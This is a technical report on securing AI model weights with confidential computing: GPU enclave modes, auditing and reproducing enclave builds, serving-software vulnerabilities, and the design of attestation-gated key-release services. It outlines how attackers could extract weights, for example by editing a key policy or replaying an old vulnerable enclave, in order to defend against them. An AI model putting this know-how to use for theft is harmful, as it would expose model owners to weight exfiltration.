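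Nvidia's first confidential computing software for Hopper allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. Nvidia later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs in a server and their four NVLink switches to one confidential virtual machine. According to Nvidia's release announcement, attestation in this mode also covers the switches. The GPUs encrypt their traffic with the CPU but not with one another. Other customers' software cannot reach the links between GPUs, because the whole group belongs to one virtual machine, but someone who taps the wiring can read the data.

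A reply on Nvidia's developer forum, in the thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attack could compromise this data and calls the mode an explicit trade-off between performance and security. It lists three obstacles: an NVLink analyser may be hard to obtain, the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and the tap might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. These would deter a technician acting alone, but a state with its own hardware laboratory could plausibly overcome all three. The draft SL5 standard requires accelerators to encrypt everything they send to each other.

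Blackwell has encryption hardware in NVLink. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, up to eight Blackwell GPUs can share one confidential virtual machine with both PCIe and NVLink traffic encrypted. Nvidia names the eight-GPU HGX B200 and HGX B300 as systems that support this.

Encrypted NVLink reached customers later than the chips did. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink did not appear at all in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. A reply said that a future driver release would add encrypted NVLink for the B200. A later post confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems work with driver 590 and full NVLink encryption. Anyone evaluating such a system should therefore check the installed driver and firmware as well as the chip model.

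### Fitting a trillion parameters

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), take up 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. The GPUs also need memory for intermediate results and conversations in progress, so the numbers below are minimums.

Each H100 in the server that Gu and colleagues used has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 1,000 gigabytes of weights need at least 13 of these GPUs. One server holds eight, with 640 gigabytes in total, so the developer has to divide the model between two servers. The model's data then crosses PCIe and NVLink within each server and a network between them. Nvidia's software encrypts the PCIe traffic but not the NVLink traffic, and its confidential mode does not cover the network. The developer needs a confidential virtual machine on each server, and the two machines must verify each other's attestations and encrypt what they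 exchange. If the developer can store the weights in 4 bits, they take up 500 gigabytes and fit on one server. The data then no longer crosses the network, but the NVLink traffic is still unencrypted.

Eight Blackwell GPUs can hold the 8-bit model, since the B200 and B300 each have more than the 125 gigabytes needed per GPU. The whole model then runs in one confidential virtual machine, with encryption on both PCIe and NVLink. A model with three trillion parameters at 8 bits would need 375 gigabytes on each of eight GPUs, more than even the newer Rubin generation provides, so the developer would again have to connect two servers and secure the network between them.

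### A whole rack, and the network beyond it

VentureBeat reports that Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, which protects a larger group of chips, at the CES trade show in January 2026. The system combines 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs in one rack. Nvidia's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* describes the rack as a single trusted execution environment. Hardware encrypts the traffic among all the GPUs and CPUs, and TDISP and IDE protect other devices attached over PCIe.

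Each Rubin GPU has up to 288 gigabytes of memory, so four could hold the trillion-parameter model. The rack's 72 GPUs have about 20.7 terabytes in total. A model with 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits would need only 35 of them, before allowing for working memory. If the rack works as Nvidia describes, a developer could serve any of today's largest models without its intermediate results leaving the rack. Gu and colleagues tested only the H100, so their results can't be used to check Nvidia's claims about Rubin.

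Nvidia's previous generation of racks, the Blackwell NVL72, pairs its GPUs with Grace CPUs, and Nvidia's comparison lists confidential computing as unavailable on Grace. Nvidia's confidential computing mode for GPUs depends on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, so these racks cannot offer the two-TEE design. Nvidia says they run many of the largest AI deployments. Blackwell GPUs do support the design in servers with suitable Intel or AMD processors, so knowing that a model runs on Blackwell does not establish whether its weights can have this protection.

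Racks connect to one another through InfiniBand or Ethernet, according to Nvidia, which does not list these networks among the links in the rack's trusted environment. The rack's network cards can encrypt traffic with IPsec or PSP, two protocols for protecting data on a network, but the operator has to set this up. The model owner also needs to know where the encryption starts, because a network card that encrypts the data receives it in readable form and so becomes part of the trusted computing base. If software in the enclave encrypts the data first, the card handles only ciphertext, but the processors do more work.

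This matters more for training than for answering users' requests. Nvidia projects that training a 10-trillion-parameter model in a month would take 16,000 Rubin GPUs, which would fill more than 220 racks. Data about the model would cross the network between the racks throughout the run.

The table summarises what Nvidia's hardware offers. Nvidia's undated product page *Confidential AI Solutions* lists all three generations as supported, but their protection differs considerably.

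| Nvidia hardware | Largest protected group | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic | Date and basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | 1 GPU | Encrypted | None | August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | Not encrypted | August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur |
| Blackwell, HGX B200 and B300 | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted | August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur; a B200 user later confirmed it with driver 590 |
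| Blackwell with Grace CPUs | None | No confidential virtual machine on the CPU | Not applicable | Inferred from Nvidia's comparison of Grace and Vera |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted | Announced January 2026, described by Nvidia |

### Laboratories that use several kinds of chip

An AI developer may run the same model on Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Nvidia's protections do not extend to the others. An AMD processor can host the confidential virtual machine for an Nvidia GPU, but this does not give AMD's own GPUs a confidential mode. Native support is possible on other types of accelerator, and Gu and colleagues cite research designs for two of them. They note that researchers generally have more freedom to customise such hardware than Nvidia's GPUs.

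For each chip, the developer needs to find out whether the host can read the accelerator's memory, which links the hardware encrypts, how many accelerators the protection covers, and whether the accelerator signs an attestation that outsiders can check. If an accelerator lacks these features, the developer is left with a bridged design.

TPUs and Trainium chips raise a further difficulty because Google and Amazon design them and also run the data centres that house them. A model owner that wants protection from its service provider therefore has to trust the same company as the chip's manufacturer. Google would need a hardware flaw or Nvidia's help to forge a valid report for an Nvidia GPU in its data centre, but could in principle forge one for a TPU without either, unless an independent party had some control over the signing keys or the manufacturing process.

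Assurances that a provider's staff cannot access its customers' workloads can reduce this risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its cloud servers. Amazon designed it to prevent access by its own operators, wrote this guarantee into its service terms and had a third party review the design. A model owner would still have to confirm that the guarantee covers the accelerator's memory and its links to other chips. A service such as Google's Private AI Compute protects users' data while Google runs its own models, so it does not show that another company could keep its weights secret from Google.

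The weights are only as safe as they are on the least protected chip that runs them. Moving half of a model's traffic to Vera Rubin racks does little to protect the weights from a provider that can read them from an unprotected accelerator elsewhere. A developer could keep its most sensitive model on hardware with native support for confidential computing, but it would have less computing capacity for that model. If it needs the other chips too, it should list their providers in its threat model as parties it has to trust.

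## Building the program that handles the weights

An enclave isolates a program from outsiders but doesn't stop the program itself from leaking the weights. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists dangers that remain inside a confidential virtual machine, including a malicious system image, vulnerable code for running the model, and an application that logs users' data. The model owner therefore has to verify what the program does before giving it the weights.

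### What the program may do with the weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the program as a model loader and invoker. It copies the encrypted weights into the enclave, obtains the key, decrypts the weights, runs the model on each prompt and returns the answer. It must do nothing else with the weights, and it must never output the weights, the key or the intermediate results, which can also reveal weights. This includes indirect outputs such as log files, detailed error messages and the copies of memory that many programs save when they crash.

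The program cannot safely contain secrets, because its image is normally unencrypted and anyone who obtains it could extract a key or a description of the architecture. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a generic program that receives the architecture and the weights as encrypted data. The same program can then run many models and may not need frequent changes.

All the enclave's traffic passes through the host, which an attacker may control. The host delivers the weights file, the replies from the key-release service and the answers to network address lookups, and it could replace any of these with data designed to trigger a bug. Encryption and signatures let the program reject forged data, but the checking code must also read the attacker's input safely.

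### Auditing the source and checking the binary

Someone has to read the source code to check that the program obeys these rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose that the model owner and the service provider either share the code with each other or publish it so that users can audit it too. Nvidia says the parties can usually agree on signed software, permitted network connections, logging rules and a key-release policy without unrestricted access to each other's code, though high-assurance deployments may still need a source review. Deployments that must protect weights from states belong in that group, since RAND requires audited code at SL4.

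A developer may not want to show its serving software to outsiders. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes running automated audits, including static analysis and AI code review, inside a TEE. The hardware would sign the results together with a hash of the source, so outsiders could see the results without seeing the code. They would still have to judge whether the audits could catch a subtle leak.

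The compiled program, or binary, may also differ from the source that the auditors read. If the service provider builds it, the model owner can't be sure that the provider has not added a way to extract the weights. A developer that builds its own program faces the same problem with a bribed engineer or a compromised build machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give three ways to check the binary:

- With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical binary. One party publishes its binary, and the others compile the source themselves and compare.
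- With binary analysis, experts use tools such as BinDiff to look for differences between the published program and its source. This works without a reproducible build, but the experts have to decide which differences are harmless and repeat the work for each release.
- A third party or an open-source project can build the program and publish evidence that it matches the source. The model owner must still verify that evidence, which normally comes from one of the other two methods.

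Only a reproducible build lets an outsider confirm the match without trusting anyone's judgement.

### From source code to a published measurement

A reproducible build of an enclave program goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer publishes the exact version of the source and lists every input to the build by its hash, including libraries, the compiler and the base system image. The instructions also fix the compiler settings, the environment variables and the folder in which the build runs.
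2. The compiler turns the source into a binary. The developer has to stop it from inserting the current time or other details that vary between machines.
3. A second tool packs the binary and its libraries into a container or a virtual machine image, with fixed file dates and a fixed file order.
4. A packaging tool turns this into an enclave image and calculates the measurement that the hardware will later report.
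5. The developer publishes the measurement. An independent party repeats the steps on its own machine and compares its result.
6. If the two measurements match, the model owner adds the value to the list that the key-release service accepts.

One unpredictable step can change the final measurement. Docker, a common tool for step 3, does not prevent this by itself, because an instruction to install a library may fetch whichever version is current that day. Nix and Bazel, two stricter build tools, require developers to specify inputs by hash.

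Few developers make their programs reproducible. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 programs for TEEs, of which only 27 came with both source code and a reference to compare against. The researchers reproduced seven from public documentation and three more with the developers' help, which left 91% of the 115 unreproducible. They also interviewed 12 developers, and only one treated reproducibility as a priority.

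For most of the programs in the 91%, the developers never published what an outsider would need to reproduce the build, so the figure does not show that the task is technically infeasible. The measurement of Microsoft's CCF framework did not match until its developers revealed the name of the folder they built it in. Versions of the NGINX web server and the MongoDB database created a new certificate during each build, which changed the measurement; creating the certificate after launch would avoid this. One interviewee said that one employee needed five to six weeks to make an existing project reproducible.

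The choice of build tool seems to affect reproducibility. Among the non-academic projects, Wilde and colleagues could reproduce three of the seven that used Nix, Bazel or a similar tool, but only three of the 57 with no specified build system. Developers who choose such tools probably already care more about reproducibility, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

An attested build is an alternative for software that is hard to reproduce. Kettle, a tool from the company Confidential.ai, compiles the program inside a confidential virtual machine and records the source version, the libraries, the compiler and the hash of the result. The hardware then signs a hash of this record. According to *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026), a verifier needs to check only a signature and a few hashes, without repeating the build. However, the evidence depends on the same kind of hardware as the enclave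 it is meant to support, so a flaw that lets an attacker forge attestations could defeat both. They would therefore not count as independent layers of defence in RAND's sense.

Neither method detects a backdoor that is already in the source or the compiler. *Dstack* (2025), which describes a framework for running containers in TEEs, cites a demonstration that a compromised compiler can insert malicious code into the programs it compiles. Two parties who use the same compromised compiler will get the same malicious binary, and their measurements will match. The compiler therefore needs its own audit and reproducible build.

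### What an inference enclave contains

The program in the enclave relies on a great deal of other software. With an Nvidia GPU, the confidential virtual machine typically contains:

- its own firmware and an operating system kernel, usually Linux;
- Nvidia's GPU driver and the software that checks the GPU's attestation;
- CUDA and libraries that speed up particular steps of a model;
- PyTorch, a widely used library that carries out the model's operations;
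- serving software such as vLLM or Nvidia's Triton Inference Server, which receives requests and schedules them on the GPU;
- software for encrypted connections and for requesting the key.

Nvidia's *vLLM Release 25.11* describes a ready-made container that includes CUDA, PyTorch, vLLM and at least four other libraries, and needs a compatible driver outside the container. Much of this software changes quickly. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* has 584 sets of changes from 270 contributors, 76 of them new to the project. An auditor who has to approve every line cannot easily keep up, but a developer that stays on an old version misses security fixes. A laboratory that runs only its own models could remove support for other models, leaving less code to audit.

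A smaller enclave would reduce the problem further. It could omit the general-purpose operating system and hold little more than the code that decrypts the weights and runs the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty base image and adding only what the program needs. But existing GPU software is built to run on a full operating system, and Nvidia's confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine, so a developer that uses these GPUs can only trim the virtual machine. A small enclave is more practical on an accelerator with native support, or for a separate task such as handling keys.

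Wilde and colleagues reproduced the builds of four of 14 non-academic projects for AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines, and six of 65 for Intel's SGX, which protects smaller enclaves. The four SEV-SNP projects show that reproducible builds are possible for confidential virtual machines, although one developer interviewed for the study thought the machines' size made them "virtually impossible". The samples are too small to show that virtual machines are easier to reproduce than enclaves.

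### Flaws in serving software

Triton, vLLM and Nvidia's drivers have all had serious flaws since 2025. These flaws would have been just as dangerous inside an enclave, because an attacker would exploit them through a channel the enclave has to keep open or from code already running inside it.

In August 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a chain of flaws in Triton. An oversized request produced an error message that revealed the name of a private memory area. Triton also let users name a memory area for their own data without checking whether it was private. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains that an attacker without a login could combine these flaws to read and change the server's internal data and potentially take over the server. If the server had been running inside an enclave, the attacker's code could then have read the decrypted weights. Nvidia fixed the flaws in version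 25.07, almost 12 weeks after Wiz reported them.

A vLLM flaw published in February 2026 also began with an error message. Operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable addresses to make attacks harder. When vLLM received an invalid image, its error message revealed one of these addresses, which reduced the possibilities an attacker had to try from 4 billion to about eight. According to *CVE-2026-22778* in the US National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could combine this leak with a bug in an image decoder to run code on the server. The flaw affected versions from 0.8.3 until vLLM's developers fixed it in 0.14.1. Nvidia's 25.11 container has version 0.11.0, so unless Nvidia had patched its copy separately, an enclave running it would have passed attestation with the flaw inside. A service that handles only text could have avoided the problem by leaving out image support.

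Nvidia's Linux driver had a flaw that let an attacker make it use memory it had already released. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187*, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists code execution and information disclosure among the possible consequences. In a confidential virtual machine, an intruder who had taken over only the serving software might have used the flaw to gain control of the whole system. Nvidia released corrected drivers, according to a May 2026 notice from OSG (2026), a US research computing consortium.

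Other flaws show that auditors must check more than the source code. Model files can include their own code, and vLLM has a setting that forbids running it. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* reports that two components ignored this setting until version 0.18.0. Code that entered an enclave this way would run without being measured. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) reports that another vLLM security check stopped working if the operator started Python in its optimised mode, which version 0.22.0 fixed. The measurement should therefore cover the launch options as well as the program, and the program should load only model files that the owner has signed.

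Fixes also take longer to install in an enclave. Each fix changes the measurement, so the model owner has to audit the change, rebuild the image and approve the new measurement. The owner must then withdraw approval from the old version, or an attacker could start the flawed program and receive the key.

### Debug mode, network access and the build system

A sound program can still leak the weights if the operator builds or configures the enclave badly. For example, the operator might leave on debug mode, which developers use to find faults and which lets the host observe what the enclave is doing. Attestation reports normally show whether debug mode is on, so an auditor can check this. The auditor can also start an enclave in debug mode with dummy weights and confirm that the key-release service rejects its request for a key.

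The flag is reliable only if the processor's firmware is sound. Google found a flaw in Intel's TDX that let a malicious host switch a confidential virtual machine to debug mode even after it had passed attestation. The CRN news article *Intel* quotes the researchers as saying that this exposed the machine's entire decrypted state. An attestation report made before the switch would still have looked normal, so the auditor must also compare the firmware version with the fixed versions in Intel's 10 February advisory (Intel, 2026).

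An attacker can use excess network permissions to send stolen weights out of the enclave. An enclave that runs a model needs to reach little more than the storage service, the key-release service and the gateway that delivers prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the list of permitted destinations may be too broad or out of date. An entry or open port that the program doesn't currently need is a sign of this. Limiting the rate of outgoing data also helps. At 1 megabyte per second, a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days to send.

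Unneeded network access can also let attackers in. LMCache is an add-on for vLLM that stores intermediate results for reuse. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported in early October that outsiders could run code on it if the operator had exposed one of its servers to the network. No fix existed at the time. An auditor would find the exposure by checking which addresses each service in the enclave accepts connections on.

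A compromised build system is hard to notice because it can add malicious code during compilation while leaving the source clean. The model owner may then approve the malicious program's measurement, and the key-release service will give it the key. An independent rebuild reveals the attack if it produces a different measurement. But if the build isn't reproducible, measurements differ anyway, so the auditor cannot tell tampering from ordinary variation. The auditor should also check the build scripts for any download whose hash the script does not verify. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk about enclave tools that developers downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

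### Do AI tools help defenders or attackers?

AI tools that find vulnerabilities could help review the large volume of code, and Clinton expects them to favour defenders. The clearest evidence of this for software in an enclave's trusted computing base comes from Google's review of TDX, the review that found the debug-mode flaw. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini model to help with the analysis and NotebookLM, another Google AI tool, to search the complex specifications. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* reports that the team found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser weaknesses and possible improvements.

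The review helped defenders, since Intel fixed the five vulnerabilities. But the team also read the code by hand and wrote its own testing tools, so the totals do not measure how much the AI contributed. The team did the work in 2025, and later models may find more. The review covered the processor's firmware, not the much larger serving software.

Attackers can use similar tools. The TDX code that Google reviewed was public, as is the source of vLLM, Triton and PyTorch. Google could put questions to Intel's engineers, and an outsider could not. But an attacker needs only one usable flaw and can exploit it until the model owner installs a fix. Intel published its advisory more than four months after the review period ended. It is unclear from the TDX review whether attackers or defenders gain more from these tools, because attackers rarely publish what they find. A model owner can improve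 its odds by running the tools on the exact version it intends to approve, before that version receives a key.

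## Releasing the decryption key only to verified code

Any genuine machine that starts an approved program can request the key to the weights from the key-release service. The service has to identify these requests even though an attacker may control the host that relays them.

### The exchange, step by step

Pattern Labs and Anthropic outline the exchange, and Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a version for its GPUs. It runs roughly as follows:

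1. The host starts the enclave, and the hardware measures the program as it loads.
2. The enclave creates a temporary key pair. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key never leaves the enclave.
3. The enclave contacts the key-release service through the host. The service replies with a fresh challenge, a random number that it has not used before.
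4. The hardware signs an attestation containing the measurement, the challenge and the public key. With an Nvidia GPU, the enclave also collects the GPU's report for the same challenge.
5. The service checks the signature, the measurement and the challenge, and whether the manufacturer has revoked any of the certificates involved.
6. If everything passes, the service encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
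7. The enclave recovers the key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

Each check blocks a different attack:

| What the service fails to check | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| The hardware's signature and the certificates behind it | Write a false report on an ordinary computer and read the key there |
| Whether the manufacturer has revoked a certificate | Use a chip that the manufacturer no longer vouches for, for example because its signing key has leaked |
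| The measurement | Run a program in a genuine enclave that copies the weights to disk |
| That the public key is part of the signed report | Replace the enclave's public key with another on the way, then decrypt the reply |
| Debug mode and the GPU's confidential mode | Start the approved program with its protection switched off and read its memory |
| The challenge | Reuse an old report, if the attacker also has the private key that belongs to it |

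The last attack needs two steps. An attacker who resends an old report receives an encrypted key, which is useless without the original enclave's private key. But the attacker may later break into that enclave and extract the private key. Without a fresh challenge, the attacker could then keep resending the old report and decrypting the keys received for as long as the policy accepted the report's contents, even if the original machine no longer existed.

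To check for revoked certificates, the service needs current information from the manufacturer. Nvidia's licence terms for confidential computing describe software that caches this information, which would suit a data centre with restricted internet access. But the cached information may be out of date. If the operator refreshes the cache weekly, the service could release a key to a chip whose certificate Nvidia revoked six days earlier. Revocation also does not protect against a stolen attestation key until the manufacturer learns of the theft.

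A service can include all these checks and still perform them incorrectly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the service validates the signature incorrectly, an attacker could substitute a malicious enclave that passes attestation. Under Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the system should refuse mismatched evidence and give a reason code. An auditor can send reports that each have one fault, such as an altered signature, an old challenge or an unapproved measurement, and check that the service rejects each one with the code for that fault. A rejection for some other reason may hide a missing check.

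The enclave also has to verify that it is talking to the real key service. If its software for encrypted connections fails to validate certificates, the host can pose as the service. The host doesn't have the key to the weights and can't learn it this way, but it could make the enclave load a different model.

### Encrypting a terabyte of weights

The key-release service never has to handle the weights, so even for a 1-terabyte model it processes only a 32-byte key. Developers commonly use envelope encryption, in which a data key (DEK) encrypts the weights and a wrapping key (KEK) encrypts the data key. The encrypted data key can be kept in ordinary storage next to the encrypted weights, while the wrapping key stays in the service. The enclave sends the service its attestation and the encrypted data key. The service decrypts the data key with the wrapping key, encrypts it again with the enclave's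 public key and returns it.

AES-GCM, a common choice for encrypting the weights, cannot encrypt a terabyte as a single message. NIST's *Special Publication 800-38D*, the US standard for AES-GCM, limits each message to 2³⁹ − 256 bits, which is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB (about 68.7 gigabytes), so the developer must split a terabyte of weights into at least 15 separately encrypted parts. A tebibyte (2⁴⁰ bytes) needs 17, because 16 parts of the maximum size fall 512 bytes short.

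The limit comes from a counter. AES-GCM generates a stream of random-looking 16-byte blocks from three inputs: the key, a nonce (a number used only once with that key) and a 32-bit counter. It then combines each block with 16 bytes of data using the XOR operation, written ⊕. After 2³² blocks, or 64 GiB, the counter returns to its starting value and the stream repeats. Suppose the same block *s* encrypts two pieces of the weights, *p*₁ and *p*₂, giving the ciphertexts *c*₁ and *c*₂:

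*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = (*p*₁ ⊕ *s*) ⊕ (*p*₂ ⊕ *s*) = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂

The encryption cancels out, so an attacker without the key learns how the two pieces differ. In a 2023 draft review of its encryption standards, NIST describes exceeding the limit as a complete breakdown in security. Software does not always prevent this mistake. The encryption library GnuTLS had no check for the limit until June 2022, when a patch by Ueno (2022), *Limit input size for AES-GCM according to SP800-38D*, added one. Developers should test that their encryption library rejects messages over the limit.

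Two parts encrypted with the same key and nonce have the same problem, however short they are. According to NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025), a repeated nonce may also expose the secret value that AES-GCM uses to detect changes. An attacker who has that value could alter the weights without the enclave detecting the change. If software picks nonces at random, NIST limits each key to 2³² messages. A single model has far fewer parts than that, and the developer can avoid chance repeats by using the part number as the nonce. But the numbering then restarts with each new version of the model, so each version needs its own data key.

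The enclave should check a whole part for changes before using any of it. This is easier with smaller parts, so 1,000 parts of 1 gigabyte each are usually more practical than 15 large ones. An attacker who controls the storage might try to rearrange the parts or mix two versions of a model. To let the enclave detect this, the developer can attach the model version, the part number and the total number of parts to each part. AES-GCM can leave this information readable and still detect changes to it.

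The data key is much easier to smuggle out than the weights. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to limit the total amount of data leaving the protected setup, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year. This would stop a thief from sending out a terabyte, but not a 32-byte key, which is all a thief who already had the encrypted file would need. The program should therefore erase the data key from memory as soon as it has loaded the weights.

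### Three places for the service

A good key-release service never reveals the wrapping key and offers only a few operations, such as decrypting a data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an attacker then doesn't need to know the wrapping key, because the service will use it for anyone its policy authorises. Anyone who can edit the policy can therefore decrypt the weights.

The most convenient place for the service is the cloud provider's own key management system, in the model owner's account. Some providers' systems can already make decryption conditional on an enclave's attestation, so the owner only has to write the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example of how this can fail on Amazon's cloud, AWS. An attacker takes over the account of one of the model owner's administrators, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, and identifies the key that protects them.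 The policy lets only the enclave decrypt the weights, but the administrator is allowed to change the policy. The attacker adds a rule granting themselves access and decrypts the weights.

In this example, the isolation, memory encryption and attestation all work as designed, but the attacker doesn't need to access the enclave. With envelope encryption, one small request to decrypt the data key is enough. The service provider doesn't need a stolen account, since it runs the key management system and could bypass the policy. This placement therefore suits only a model owner who trusts both the provider and everyone who administers the account.

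The model owner can instead run the service on its own machine, either in its own building or with a different cloud company. In Nvidia's flow, the model provider loads the keys into a system on its own premises. Moving the service removes an attacker's route to the policy through the cloud account. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that it eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, which is too strong because someone still administers the new service. Nvidia lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that its design does not cover.

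Nvidia's FLARE is software for training a model across several organisations. The *FLARE Confidential Federated AI Deployment Guide* has the administrator put the policy, a script that updates it and a private key for authentication in one folder. An attacker who copied that folder and could reach the service might be able to install a new policy. The service also can't update individual rules, so the administrator has to replace the entire rule file to add one confidential virtual machine. A reviewer then has to compare the whole file each time, or a harmful rule could go unnoticed in a routine change.

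Running the service also takes considerable engineering. The model owner has to protect the keys, secure a connection across an outside network and correctly validate attestations from every type of hardware it uses. If the connection fails, new enclaves can't get the key, but enclaves that already have the weights in memory can keep running.

The remaining option is to run the service inside the same enclave as the model. The enclave generates the key and never sends it out, so no administrator elsewhere can authorise its release. RAND's SL4 requires the key to originate in the TEE and stay there, which leads to this placement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude in their paper that SL4 and SL5 effectively require it. Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), co-wrote the RAND report, so the paper's interpretation is probably what RAND intended, but the two documents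 are not independent support for the requirement.

### Why a service inside the enclave is hard to build

An enclave normally loses the contents of its memory when it stops. If the only copy of the key was in that memory, nobody can decrypt the stored weights again. The enclave could avoid this with private storage that survives a restart, or with a secret source of random numbers that lets it generate the same key again. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that some current enclaves based on virtual machines have neither. As an alternative, they describe an enclave that never shuts down and keeps the key in its encrypted memory. A crash or power cut would destroy the key.

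A second enclave could hold a spare copy of the key, but the two would have to verify each other's attestations before sharing it. A security update changes the program's measurement, so the old enclave also needs a rule for deciding which new program may receive the key. Whoever can approve that new program has much the same power as an administrator who can edit a policy.

The arrangement also scales poorly. If each enclave had its own key and never shared it, each would need its own encrypted copy of the weights. A thousand enclaves running a 1-terabyte model would need a petabyte of storage. A compromise is to put the service that releases the data key in a small, separate enclave, which gives the key only to other attested enclaves. No person would then see either key in readable form. It is unclear whether this satisfies RAND, because that depends on whether several enclaves count as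 one TEE.

*Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* (2024) describes a comparable service that Microsoft uses for users' prompts. This "confidential and transparent" key management service generates keys, replaces them periodically and releases them only to confidential virtual machines that meet its policy. Before sending a prompt, users can check evidence that the service manages the keys. Losing the only key to a model's weights would make the encrypted copy unusable, whereas losing a prompt key is a minor problem because users can encrypt their next prompt with a new one.

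Newer hardware may give an enclave somewhere permanent to keep a key. Microsoft describes a security module for each Azure server, the Azure Integrated HSM, which protects keys while programs use them and supports a secure link to confidential computing environments. But the model owner would have to trust a Microsoft device in a Microsoft data centre, so the module would be weak evidence of protection from Microsoft itself.

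For an owner that doesn't trust its cloud provider, running the service on its own machine is currently the more practical choice, although it doesn't meet the SL4 condition.

### Old enclaves and old keys

A policy that was correct when the owner wrote it can become dangerous later. Suppose version 1 of an enclave program has a serious flaw, and the developer moves every server to version 2 but leaves the old measurement on the approved list. An attacker gets a copy of version 1, which is often easy because enclave images are normally not encrypted, and runs it on genuine hardware. The program passes every check because its measurement is still approved, so the service gives it the key. The attacker then exploits the flaw to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

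However, operators may need to undo a bad update, so Nvidia's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells them to preserve the values needed for a rollback when they change the image. The owner can archive these values and require a new approval before the service accepts them again. During an update, both versions have to be on the list for a while, so the old one should have an expiry date. If the update fixes a security flaw, the owner may have to withdraw the old version at once and accept an interruption in service.

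Removing a measurement from the approved list stops only future key releases. An enclave that already has the key can keep using the weights until someone shuts it down. After an urgent fix, the owner therefore has to restart the running enclaves as well as edit the list.

Regularly replacing keys limits the damage if one leaks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one key, and note that large files reach a key's safe limits faster than most data does. With envelope encryption, the owner can replace the wrapping key by re-encrypting only the 32-byte data key, not the terabyte of weights. If the data key itself may have leaked, the owner has to re-encrypt all the weights with a new data key and delete the old files. Nvidia notes in its appendix that replacing a model key can change the release policy, so each replacement needs the same review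 as any other policy change.

### Encrypted weights that a thief keeps for later

An attacker may steal the encrypted weights and wait for a way to decrypt them, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The opportunity could come from a break-in at the key-release service, a mathematical advance against the encryption or a powerful quantum computer. Re-encrypting the owner's files with new keys doesn't protect the stolen copy. Destroying every copy of the old wrapping key helps against a later break-in, because the service can then no longer decrypt the stolen data key, but it doesn't help if the encryption itself fails.

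The messages between the enclave and the service may be an easier target than the file. Quantum computers threaten the older public-key algorithms much more than they threaten AES with 256-bit keys. A thief with the encrypted file and a recording of step 6 would need to break only the public-key encryption to get the data key. The exchange should therefore use newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

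Storage buckets that hold encrypted weights should be tightly guarded even if the encryption is good. The SL5 device that RAND proposed would keep the weights only inside a TEE, so an outside thief would have no encrypted file to steal.

### Logging, and keeping the service offline

The service should record every request, including those it refuses. In normal operation, each key release matches an enclave the operator has just started, so a release with no matching start points to an error or a theft. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies sending the service's attestation logs, without user data, to the security monitoring system. Records of policy changes should go there too, because in the AWS example the edited policy is the first clear sign of the attack.

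An attacker with an administrator's account might delete these records. At SL4, RAND requires hardware that makes the logs impossible to edit, such as a one-way link that carries them to a separate network. It also calls for an alert for any communication outside a small set of well-understood patterns. But logs cannot prevent the theft. By the time someone reads the alert, the attacker may already have the data key, which the owner can't take back.

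For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key-release service offline by default and connecting it only when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. An intruder who edits the service's policy then has to wait for the next connection, which gives the owner time to notice. This works well for a model that a few researchers start once a week, but a public product that starts new servers throughout the day would need the service connected almost all the time. After a widespread crash, users would also have to wait for someone to reconnect it. If the service keeps its key only in memory, the owner has to disconnect it from the network without switching it off, because switching it off would erase the key.

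### What an auditor should ask about the policy

The written policy may name only the enclave, so an auditor also has to find out who can change it or get around it.

- **Who can edit the policy, and can one person do it alone?** The answer should list people and roles, including the cloud provider's staff. RAND's rules for sensitive code, two approvers and a 24-hour wait, would suit policy changes as well.
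- **Who can give themselves that right?** An administrator who cannot edit the policy may be able to join the group that can, reset a colleague's password or restore an old policy from a backup.
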